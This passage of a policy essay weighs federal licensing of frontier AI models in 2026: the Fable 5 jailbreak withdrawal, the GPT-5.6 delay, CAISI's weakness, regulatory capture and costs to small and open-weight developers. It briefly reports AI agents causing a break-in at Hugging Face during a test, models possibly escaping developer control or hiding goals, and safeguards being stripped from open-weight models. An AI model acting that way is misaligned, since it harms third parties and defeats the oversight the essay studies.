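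Sexton complains more specifically that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had capabilities similar to Fable 5's but got very different treatment. The source he cites compares the two models at coding. It does not show that their safeguards were equally easy to defeat, the relevant question in a case about a jailbreak. The delay to GPT-5.6 also shows that OpenAI faced some control. Still, the government withdrew Anthropic's model after its launch, whereas OpenAI could plan around a request and keep serving its early users.

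There are reasons to suspect that politics influenced both cases. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had designated it a supply-chain risk. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. None of this proves that politics decided either case. A newly discovered jailbreak is an obvious security reason to restrict a model, whoever built it.

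Nobody can settle the question without knowing the government's reasons. If the Commerce Department had published a finding on the jailbreak, even with the technical details removed, outsiders could have compared it with the treatment of GPT-5.5. The Center would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Those safeguards would make favoritism easier to detect, though a president could still pressure the officials who decide.

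### Third Way's case for mandatory vetting

Sexton proposes replacing arbitrary control with a mandatory review before release. A model that failed could not be released to the public. He argues that the government can already veto releases, and that a statute would make those decisions depend on evidence instead of a company's relationship with the White House.

He proposes a tiered review in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model first. Any decision to block a release would be time-limited and reversible where possible. Evaluators would consult agencies that hold classified information and publish as much as they could. He would have either CAISI or government-licensed private verifiers do the review. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and he wants to raise it to at least $100 million a year.

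His strongest point is that although the FRONTIER Act and the earlier Great American AI Act create a lot of oversight, neither requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. In the Fable case, the government had evaluated the company's models but made its decision only after another company reported a jailbreak. If evaluators had been required to decide before the public got access, they would have had to say in advance how serious a jailbreak must be to stop a release.

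He also accepts that speed is a problem, since developers release models every few months and agencies such as the FDA can take years. The 12-day review of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that officials can move faster, because nobody has published what the review involved and a superficial review could be just as quick.

Like the events that inspired it, the plan focuses more on misuse than on loss of control. Sexton wants vetting to ensure that models "cannot be used to cause catastrophic harm", and his main examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks by people. He wants evaluations throughout development, but the only binding decision comes at release, so a company whose model failed the review could keep using it in-house, where a loss of control might begin. His central question, whether a model is safe to release, is broad enough to include evidence that the model can be controlled, though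 Congress would have to make that explicit.

### What the episode can tell Congress about a statutory license

In June, the federal government showed that it can stop a frontier model quickly. It cut off public access to Fable 5 with one directive and delayed GPT-5.6 with a request. It is therefore hard to argue against licensing on the grounds that the government cannot hold back a release, at least for models that a company runs on its own servers. Neither case involved published weights, which the government could not have recalled.

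The GPT-5.6 delay also suggests that broad legal grounds are not enough by themselves. Officials were making a request, so they were not limited to the evidence a licensing statute would let them demand. Nothing in the June order prevented them from asking OpenAI to show that its staff could stop a large group of agents, but there is no public sign that they did. If Congress wants evidence of control, it should require applicants to submit it rather than merely permit officials to ask for it. However, the summer's worst incidents were not yet public when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, and officials might ask for more today.

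Export controls, which were aimed at misuse, did not become a binding check on loss of control. This does not show that a licensing body would fail in the same way, because export controls were a poor tool for the job and a statute could provide a better one. The complaints about favoritism do not show that licensing leads to favoritism either, because they concern a system with no published criteria and no duty to give reasons. Congress could require a licensing body to publish its criteria and explain its decisions.

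It is also unclear whether holding models back made anyone safer. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what officials found during the 12 days, whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, and whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak before Fable 5 returned. Even then, two models from two companies under one administration would be a small sample.

The executive branch's actions in 2026 provide almost no evidence about licensing the training of models. The government's binding action in June restricted access to finished models, and its request to OpenAI concerned a launch. The accord calls for alignment monitoring during training, but this is only a pledge, so no official has yet had to decide whether a developer's evidence was good enough for a training run to begin.

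## Who tests, who decides, and the danger of regulatory capture

An official making that decision will depend on whoever tested the model or inspected the training site. The testers could be civil servants, employees of a private firm or the developer's own staff. Congress would have to choose among them, and its choice would affect how easily an AI company could influence the result.

### Three arrangements for testing

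The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could examine models that customers never see and watch agents at work on the developer's own network. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly stations inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would instead hire private verifiers licensed by the government. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) points out the usual weakness of such arrangements, which is that the company being audited pays the auditor. Khan also doubts that AI needs private verifiers yet. Governments turn to private assessors when they have too many products to examine, but there are only about five frontier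 developers, and officials might be ready to test their models sooner than a new private industry would. Khan would still accept a mix of government and private testing, because the workload could grow quickly if every model version and internal use needed a review.

A company can also assess itself by writing a safety framework, testing its models under it, and later letting an outsider check the work. Ziosi (2026) explains this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, and rules that come too early might lock in bad policy, so the state lets companies design their own precautions and has government bodies verify their claims. OpenAI's blueprint would add a yearly compliance audit, much like the FRONTIER Act's for large developers. Khan objects that the auditor would not check whether the company's public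 report was complete or its redactions were justified. A regulator could check both if the company had to file an unredacted copy confidentially.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the model | Who can say no | If the review runs late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators inside the company | Taxpayers, unless Congress charges fees | Officials, including models in internal use | The Commerce Secretary, under the SAFE AI Act | The model waits if the law requires approval; otherwise the developer can go ahead |
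| Licensed private verifiers, as in the July FRONTIER Act | The developer | The verifier, which can also ask for company records | Only the Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The developer can go ahead |
| Company self-assessment with a yearly audit | The developer | The developer's staff; the auditor mainly checks procedures | The developer | The developer can go ahead, and may have released several models before the audit |

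Private verifiers could also serve a real licensing system, as they would under Schiff's MONITOR Act. In September, ARI (2026) and its allies told the Senate that audits must be both mandatory and independent. A private verifier could meet that standard only if the developer had no influence over the verifier's income.

For loss of control, the tester's access matters more than who employs them. An auditor who visits once a year will see little of a company whose agents gain new permissions every week. An evaluator who works on site is much more likely to notice these changes, but also to befriend the company's staff, which raises the risk of capture.

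### When the review runs late

OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, which Khan calls "automatic permission."

Suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs 30 days per model, and the law allows 45 days. Four developers submit models in the same week. The teams finish two models on day 30 and would finish the other two on day 60, but those two can go on sale on day 45. This could happen without collusion, because competitors often release models close together. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly. Congress could fix that by not counting the days evaluators spend waiting for an answer, and Khan suggests a limited extension in place of automatic release.

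Under a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. Each week of waiting loses the developer money, which gives it a reason to lobby Congress for a well-staffed regulator. If permission were automatic, the developer would have little reason to object to an understaffed one.

Waiting puts pressure on officials, though. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the two months before a target date were several times as likely as others to have serious problems later, such as withdrawal for safety reasons. FDA officials disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, a deadline can weaken a review even when missing it does not lead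 to automatic approval.

### CAISI's budget and leadership

CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. (Sexton's figure, from Third Way, was $15 million.) The article calls the center "tiny" but gives no headcount. If each employee costs $300,000 in salary, benefits and overhead, $10 million pays for at most about 33 people and leaves nothing for computers. The developer in the earlier training example would spend nearly $10 million on chips in a day.

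The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent agency has filled in since. CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

CAISI is also moving closer to the president. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a news report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science and cyber advisers. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring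 the center more money and attention. Both could happen, and it is not clear that a bigger budget would make up for having less freedom to report bad news.

Congress could make CAISI more secure by writing it into law and authorizing funding for it. A House committee approved a bill from Obernolte in June that would do both, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act draft implied about $100 million a year. Running the tests is fairly cheap, but even with that funding, Khan expects a shortage of experts, whom AI companies pay far more, and of computers cleared for classified work.

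### Whether a regulator can be independent of the president

Congress used to protect regulators from political pressure by creating commissions whose members the president could fire only for good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had fired commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was inconsistent with his priorities, without alleging wrongdoing. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

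An AI licensing body would very probably fall under the same rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court as saying that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Refusing a company permission to train a model fits that description. The Court upheld similar protections for the Federal Reserve the same day, but it relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would not have. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a commissioner of the NRC, the usual model for licensing AI. Hanson said that the White House gave no cause.

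Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. For a licensing body, the effect depends heavily on which decision needs the extra votes. Suppose a commission of five needs four votes to grant a license. A president who fires two members for opposing a favored company leaves three, and nobody gets a license until the Senate confirms a replacement. If refusing a license took four votes, the same two firings would make refusal impossible. Neither version protects a company the president dislikes, because he can block its license by leaving seats empty.

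Another option is to separate testing from deciding. The Court accepted that not every federal office carries executive power, citing *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which treated collecting and publishing information differently from enforcing the law. A body that only tested models and published its findings would therefore have a better claim to protection than one that granted licenses, although a power to demand model weights might weaken that claim. The Court also left open whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by department heads. This could matter for CAISI because the Great American AI Act draft would have let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The president could still overrule a protected tester by giving orders to the Secretary, but only after the test results were public.

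A mistake here would be hard to undo. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, noted that a president would probably veto any attempt to take back an agency's powers, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses. Presidential control also gives companies another way to influence licensing, because a developer that cannot persuade the evaluators can try to persuade the White House.

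### How to tell whether an industry has captured its regulator

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Each company gains far more from a favorable rule than any member of the public loses, so companies put far more effort into politics. Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. The limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railroads carried freight too far for trucks to compete much.

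Stigler's theory explains why companies would try to capture a regulator, but it is easy to overuse because almost any rule that a company likes, even a good one, can look like capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that anyone alleging capture must first describe what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do more good than harm. A licensing body weakly captured by AI companies could therefore still be worth having.

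Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly that it would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

- agenda-setting, or shaping which problems lawmakers discuss (15 of the 17 interviews)
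- advocacy, such as lobbying (13)
- academic capture, for example by funding research (10)
- managing the information that policymakers receive (9)
- officials' deference to people with high status (7)
- influence over the media (7)

The study's seventeen interviews can show which methods informed people believe the companies use, but not how often those methods worked, so they do not prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The study also predates the events of 2025 and 2026.

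In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether the drug regulator's method, in which a company must run experiments and then get approval, would suit frontier AI. They found that it fits poorly in several ways. A drug is a fixed product, but an AI model keeps changing and other companies build on it, so it is hard to say what the product is. The potential harms are also much less certain than a drug's side effects, and they can spread. They suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first. The poor fit also makes capture easier, because officials who can't define the product or measure the harm will need the applicant's help to do both.

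The FDA does have one defense that CAISI lacks. Carpenter's history of the agency, *Reputation and Power* (2010), traces much of its strength to its reputation for protecting patients, which officials wanted to keep. CAISI can hardly earn such a reputation without publishing its findings.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI's Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. When he testified there again in May 2025, Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and adopted a heavy-handed process of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous." The question was leading, and in 2023 Altman had wanted licenses only for models much more capable than those of the time, so the two statements don't flatly contradict each other. But models improved enormously in those two years, which by his own earlier reasoning strengthened the case for a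 license. Competition and a friendlier administration are therefore more likely explanations for the change than new evidence about safety.

The June 2026 blueprint falls between the two positions because it requires testing but includes no veto. Anthropic published a competing framework eight days later. Khan describes it as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed testing. Anthropic also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

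The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

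These thresholds are about the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and Anthropic took them from California law, though they attracted a lot of criticism. The draft's procedure is much weaker than the Act's. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend a model and hold a hearing afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to petition a federal court. Hashim reports that the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

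Evaluators would supply the evidence, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. LawAI's Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

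*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement defending the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He promised to revise the language on state laws. He also said the draft would not affect export controls and other national security powers, which is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model.

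There is a good argument for involving a court. After *Slaughter*, a federal judge is one of the few decision-makers a president can't fire, and Anthropic had just lost a model to an order the government never explained. Mowshowitz replies that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should take the model down first and argue later. Fast court review after a suspension would largely address both concerns. Hashim adds that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its security rules and treatment of containment failures.

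None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The companies' intentions are fairly clear, at least in opposing a veto, and federal policy did move away from licensing after 2023. But the administration changed and competition with China became a bigger concern, so it is hard to know how much of that shift the companies caused. Anthropic's draft met so much resistance that the company agreed to rewrite part of it. In November Amodei asked for much stronger rules, including limits on internal training. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes a chilly reception outside his company. An industry that had captured Congress would not have such trouble getting its proposals accepted. The record looks more like repeated attempts to keep the final decision with the companies or the courts. That is closer to the weak regulation that Wei's experts feared than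 to Stigler's account of an industry acquiring regulation for itself.

### Why loss of control makes capture easier

The government can write tests for misuse without asking an AI company what to look for. Its scientists know which steps in making a nerve agent are hard, and its intelligence agencies know how foreign hackers work.

Officials have much less to draw on when judging whether a developer can control its model. The people who have watched hundreds of agents misbehave mostly work for the companies, and so do many of the people who invented the tests. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measurements with the developers, using data they supply. Khan considers this the most durable source of influence in the plan, because whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. A company that wrote a test its own models happened to pass could get nearly everything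 it wanted without weakening the text of the law.

The small supply of experts also makes it harder to keep regulators separate from industry. Since working on the Carnegie report, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, while another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but they show how often the same few people will deal with each other as regulators and developers.

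The risk of loss of control probably makes regulatory capture a worse problem, but not a hopeless one. Outsiders can still challenge a company's account, as METR did with Anthropic's February risk report. Rival developers also have the expertise to do this, and a commercial reason to report each other's failures.

A license also gives companies a reason to share what they know. Some evidence, such as the result of a shutdown drill, takes little expertise to judge, and the more a licensing body relies on such evidence, the less it needs the company to explain it.

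### Remedies and their costs

**Conflict-of-interest rules** have to allow for CAISI's need for people from AI companies. Khan expects a revolving door to be almost unavoidable and recommends recusals, firewalls and waiting periods, none of which OpenAI's blueprint mentions. Research on other agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann's *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi's *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which doesn't suggest that they won jobs by being lenient.

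The patent study is closer to licensing, since examiners also decide on individual applications. Barring officials from joining any company whose application they had recently handled would directly address the study's finding. A long ban on all AI work after they leave would be safer in theory, but it might leave the agency with nobody who understood the models. Under any version of the rules, officials should not hold shares in the companies they review.

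**Published reasons** would be most useful for approvals, because a captured regulator would err mostly by approving applications it should deny. American administrative law generally requires an agency to explain briefly why it denied an application, but has no equally general rule for approvals. The FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments of new drugs that it approves, and an AI agency could do the same with the test questions and security details removed. A determined official could still favor a company, but would have to write down an argument that others could check against the next decision.

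A developer can sue when an agency refuses it a license, but a member of the public usually can't sue over an approval. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that doctors who objected to the FDA's looser rules for an abortion drug could not sue, because the rules had not injured them. If only companies can sue, officials learn that they risk a lawsuit when they refuse a license but not when they approve one.

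Congress can partly correct this by letting people whose interests a license might affect ask for a hearing, as it did for nuclear power. The labor unions used that right to make the Commission defend its permit for the Michigan reactor. An AI law could also fund an independent team to argue against each major application, in the way Clymer and colleagues suggested. But challenges can take years, as the reactor case did. If a model will be out of date in six months, regulators would have to hear objections during the review itself.

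Fees from developers could easily fund the licensing agency. Five developers paying $20 million each would raise $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's current budget. The NRC already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. The danger is that the licensing agency would come to treat developers as customers. The FDA renegotiates its drug fees with the industry every five years, and those negotiations also cover target dates for reviews. Developers would have less to bargain with if Congress fixed the fee by law and they owed it whatever the agency decided.

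Who chooses the tester matters, as well as who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

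An AI licensing body could copy most of this by collecting the fees itself, assigning a verifier to each developer and repeating a sample of the tests. It could easily repeat a shutdown drill or a search of the agents' activity logs. A verifier's opinion that a model has no hidden goals would be much harder to check, since a second team might use the same unreliable methods and make the same mistake.

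## Whether licensing protects established companies

Licensing could help the companies already at the frontier even if no company has captured the licensing body. Applicants must spend money and wait for approval, and some developers, especially those that publish their models' weights, may be unable to meet the conditions.

### What compliance and waiting would cost

Suppose getting and keeping a license costs $30 million a year in staff, testing and security work, and every developer waits three months for permission to release its main model. One company spends $1 billion a year on AI research and another spends $50 billion. The smaller company builds one model at a time, so it wastes half of what it spends on research during the wait. The larger one can move most of its staff and chips to other projects, so it wastes only 10%. All these figures are assumptions, and the real cost of compliance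 could be several times higher or lower.

| | Company spending $1 billion a year | Company spending $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance bill | $30 million (3% of research spending) | $30 million (0.06%) |
| Research spending during the wait | $250 million | $12.5 billion |
| Part of it wasted | $125 million (12.5%) | $1.25 billion (2.5%) |
| Total cost | $155 million (15.5%) | $1.28 billion (2.6%) |
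| Total cost if the law exempts developers that spend under $10 billion in three years | Nothing | $1.28 billion (2.6%) |

As a share of spending, compliance costs the smaller company 50 times as much as the larger one, but waiting for the review costs the smaller company four times as much as compliance. Shortening the review by one month would save it about $42 million, more than eliminating its compliance bill would. This result depends on how well a company can use the waiting time. If the smaller company also wasted only 10% of that time, its total cost would fall to $55 million, or 5.5% of its spending.

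The table leaves out lost sales, which widen the gap. The larger company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a start-up with no product on sale has no sales income. If the start-up had enough cash for a year, the wait would use up a quarter of that cash.

An understaffed agency could unintentionally add to the larger company's advantage. A month's delay costs that company about $417 million, ten times what it costs the smaller one, so officials who wanted to keep the total cost of delay low would review the larger company's model first.

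Congress could exempt smaller companies. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that tying the bill's coverage to research spending lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. His argument appears in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. The last row of the table uses the spending threshold for the act's top tier, which *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates would cover roughly five companies. A company that spends $1 billion a year would spend only $3 billion over the 36 months that count, so it would need no license, and the smaller company would now have the cost advantage.

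However, an exempt company could afford the 87-day training run in the earlier example, which cost $833 million and used 15 times the usual compute threshold, and it would not have to show anyone that it could stop its agents. The exemption's spending cutoff would also penalize growth. A company whose spending rose from $3.3 billion to $3.4 billion a year would face the compliance bill and the wait, and if it wasted half its spending while it waited, it would lose $455 million.

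It would be safer to require a license from every developer above the compute threshold and make the cost depend on size. The agency could do most of the testing itself and recover the expense through a fee proportional to research spending. At 0.06%, the smaller company would pay $600,000 and the larger one $30 million.

### Evidence from privacy law, licensed jobs and medicine

Nobody has measured how licensing affects competition among AI developers, but economists have studied other rules that raise the cost of entering a market.

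Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites during that year. The researchers visited each site repeatedly, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which outside technology vendors it used, for example to sell advertising or count visitors. One week after enforcement began, sites had reduced their use of vendors by 15%. They tended to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

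Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before the law. The rebound is hard to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for years and the researchers had no clean group of unaffected sites for comparison. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about penalties.

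The study supports the concern that a hospital or bank might choose a large AI developer because a large developer seems less likely to lose its license. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI licensing, because the GDPR did not require vendors to get a license, and the web, unlike frontier AI, had thousands of small vendors that could lose business.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new apps. Most apps are cheap to make, so even a modest legal cost can deter developers. Developing a frontier model costs far more than legal compliance, so the same legal cost should deter fewer developers.

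*How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), by Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, compared areas on either side of state borders where the two states had different licensing laws. It found that requiring a license reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27% on average. The comparison is convincing because the two sides of a border usually have similar economies. It shows that licensing can keep out a lot of people, but the percentage means little for an industry as small as frontier AI, where a 20% drop among five developers would be one company.

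Medical devices are a better comparison, since regulators must approve complicated new products without always knowing how to test them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than later entrants, and that small companies were less likely to go first. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines.

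In AI, the leading developers would usually apply first. The agency would probably take longer to review the first application for a model that could run a research laboratory by itself, and later applicants would benefit from the agency's experience. That would help companies trying to catch up, and clear guidelines would also help any small company that reached a new capability before the leaders did.

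Drug regulation is a less encouraging precedent. Lacy Glenn Thomas concluded in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that FDA rules severely damaged research productivity at small American drug companies, while the largest companies lost less and gained sales because they faced weaker competition. But different rules about evidence can change that result. In 1984 Congress made it much easier for makers of generic drugs to rely on the original manufacturer's proof of safety and effectiveness. Generics grew from about 19% of American prescriptions to about 90%, helped by laws that let pharmacists substitute them.

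### The critics' case and the cost of training

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an early case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argues that a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as the best existing model, and that an undemocratic board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world. He worries more about access, because people with a full, unrestricted model can do far more than people who reach it through a company's website, and can use it to build the next model faster.

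AI agents now do much of the research at leading companies, so Howard's worry about access is more pressing than it was in 2023. Licensing models only at release has a related problem. If officials take three months to approve a model and the developer's staff can use it in the meantime, the company gets three months of exclusive use. A review before internal deployment would reduce this advantage, because the company would have to wait too.

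Howard would regulate how people use AI but not how it is developed, because he argues that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with this view, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. Howard could answer that a model with tools and a task is already in use. But then a rule about use would have to apply inside the developer's laboratory, where he wanted to keep regulators out.

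Market-oriented writers have put more weight on delay. Adam Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, that a bad national policy could hurt small-business innovation and American competitiveness. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in 2026 by the newsletter Out of Control, argues that large companies can pay for lawyers and survive a late launch, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers cannot, but it gives no measurements for AI.

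The newsletter also contrasts AI models, which often last 10 to 15 months, with drugs, which take 10 to 15 years to develop. Most of those years go into discovery and trials, and the FDA usually aims to review a new drug application in about ten months. But even a ten-month review would take up most of the commercial life of many models.

After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warned that unexplained controls would make companies "slow-walk new models", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*. They are probably right that unpredictability discourages investment, but a license with published criteria would be more predictable than that restriction was.

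Supporters of licensing can reply that training costs already keep most entrants out. Howard put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million in 2023. A $30 million compliance bill would add less than 4% to the cost of the $833 million training run in the earlier example, and a company that can raise $833 million can probably raise another $30 million.

The market has also become concentrated without a licensing requirement. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of what businesses spend on deploying AI, up from 50% a year earlier. But the order among the three can change. The Chinese-language article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports from the same survey that Google's share of business spending on access to language models fell from 21% to 9%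 in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55%.

The reply is strong on compliance costs but weaker on the risk of refusal. If investors think there is a 20% chance that officials will block a model after the company has paid to train it, they will need a payoff 25% larger when the model succeeds. A company with ten models in development can absorb one refusal, but a start-up with a single model cannot. Requiring permission before training is easier on newcomers if officials also fix the release tests in advance, because a refused applicant hasn't yet paid for training.

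The reply also weakens as training gets cheaper. If better methods cut the cost of that run by a factor of ten, the same compliance costs would equal 36% of the new total. Congress would then have to choose between keeping newcomers out and exempting a model just as capable as before.

### Whether proof of control favors the largest companies

Requiring developers to show that they can control their models might seem to favor the companies with the most researchers and data. After its incidents, Anthropic could search about 481 million transcripts for similar behavior. A new developer has no such archive, and it may have no earlier model good enough to monitor the new one. If the licensing body expected every applicant to have a large in-house team study its model's internal workings, only a few companies could comply.

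But the amount of evidence needed depends on what the model can do and how widely people use it. A less capable model may qualify for a license simply because it could not cause a catastrophe. The developer of GPT-6 Astra can no longer make that argument. A model that performs a few thousand risky tasks a day also needs far fewer clean trials than one that performs millions.

A controllability condition would therefore apply to the leading companies first, and officials would have many questions about their record in 2026. It would be hardest on a small company that built a very capable model before it had enough staff to supervise it. That company could fairly complain about the expense, but a runaway agent from a small developer is no less dangerous.

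Congress could reduce the cost of compliance without lowering the standard. An agency could publish tested designs for sealed computers, lend applicants its monitoring software and run shutdown drills at its own expense. Small developers could then reuse much of what the leaders had learned, somewhat as generic drug makers rely on the original maker's trials. They could not reuse everything, because a shutdown system that works in one company's data center might fail in another's.

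Whether licensing protects established companies depends largely on whether the rules specify results or methods. Any company can try to show, for example, that its staff can stop 300 agents within a minute. If the rules instead required the particular tests that Anthropic or OpenAI invented, those companies would have a head start that had little to do with safety.

### Developers who publish their weights

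Even a rich developer can't monitor or stop a model once it has published the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that a user can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer can then argue only that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without safeguards. If a license required lasting control, officials would have to refuse the release of any open-weight model capable enough to be dangerous.

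Refusals like this would also affect competition among companies that use AI. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* lists lower costs and lower barriers to entry among the benefits that supporters see in open models. 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) gives the example of Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees whose monthly bill for Anthropic's Claude had grown larger than its payroll. In June, Lindy switched to DeepSeek-V4, an open-weight Chinese model, and said its AI running costs fell by about 95%.

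A compute threshold would exempt many open models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. An American company could have published the same model without a license.

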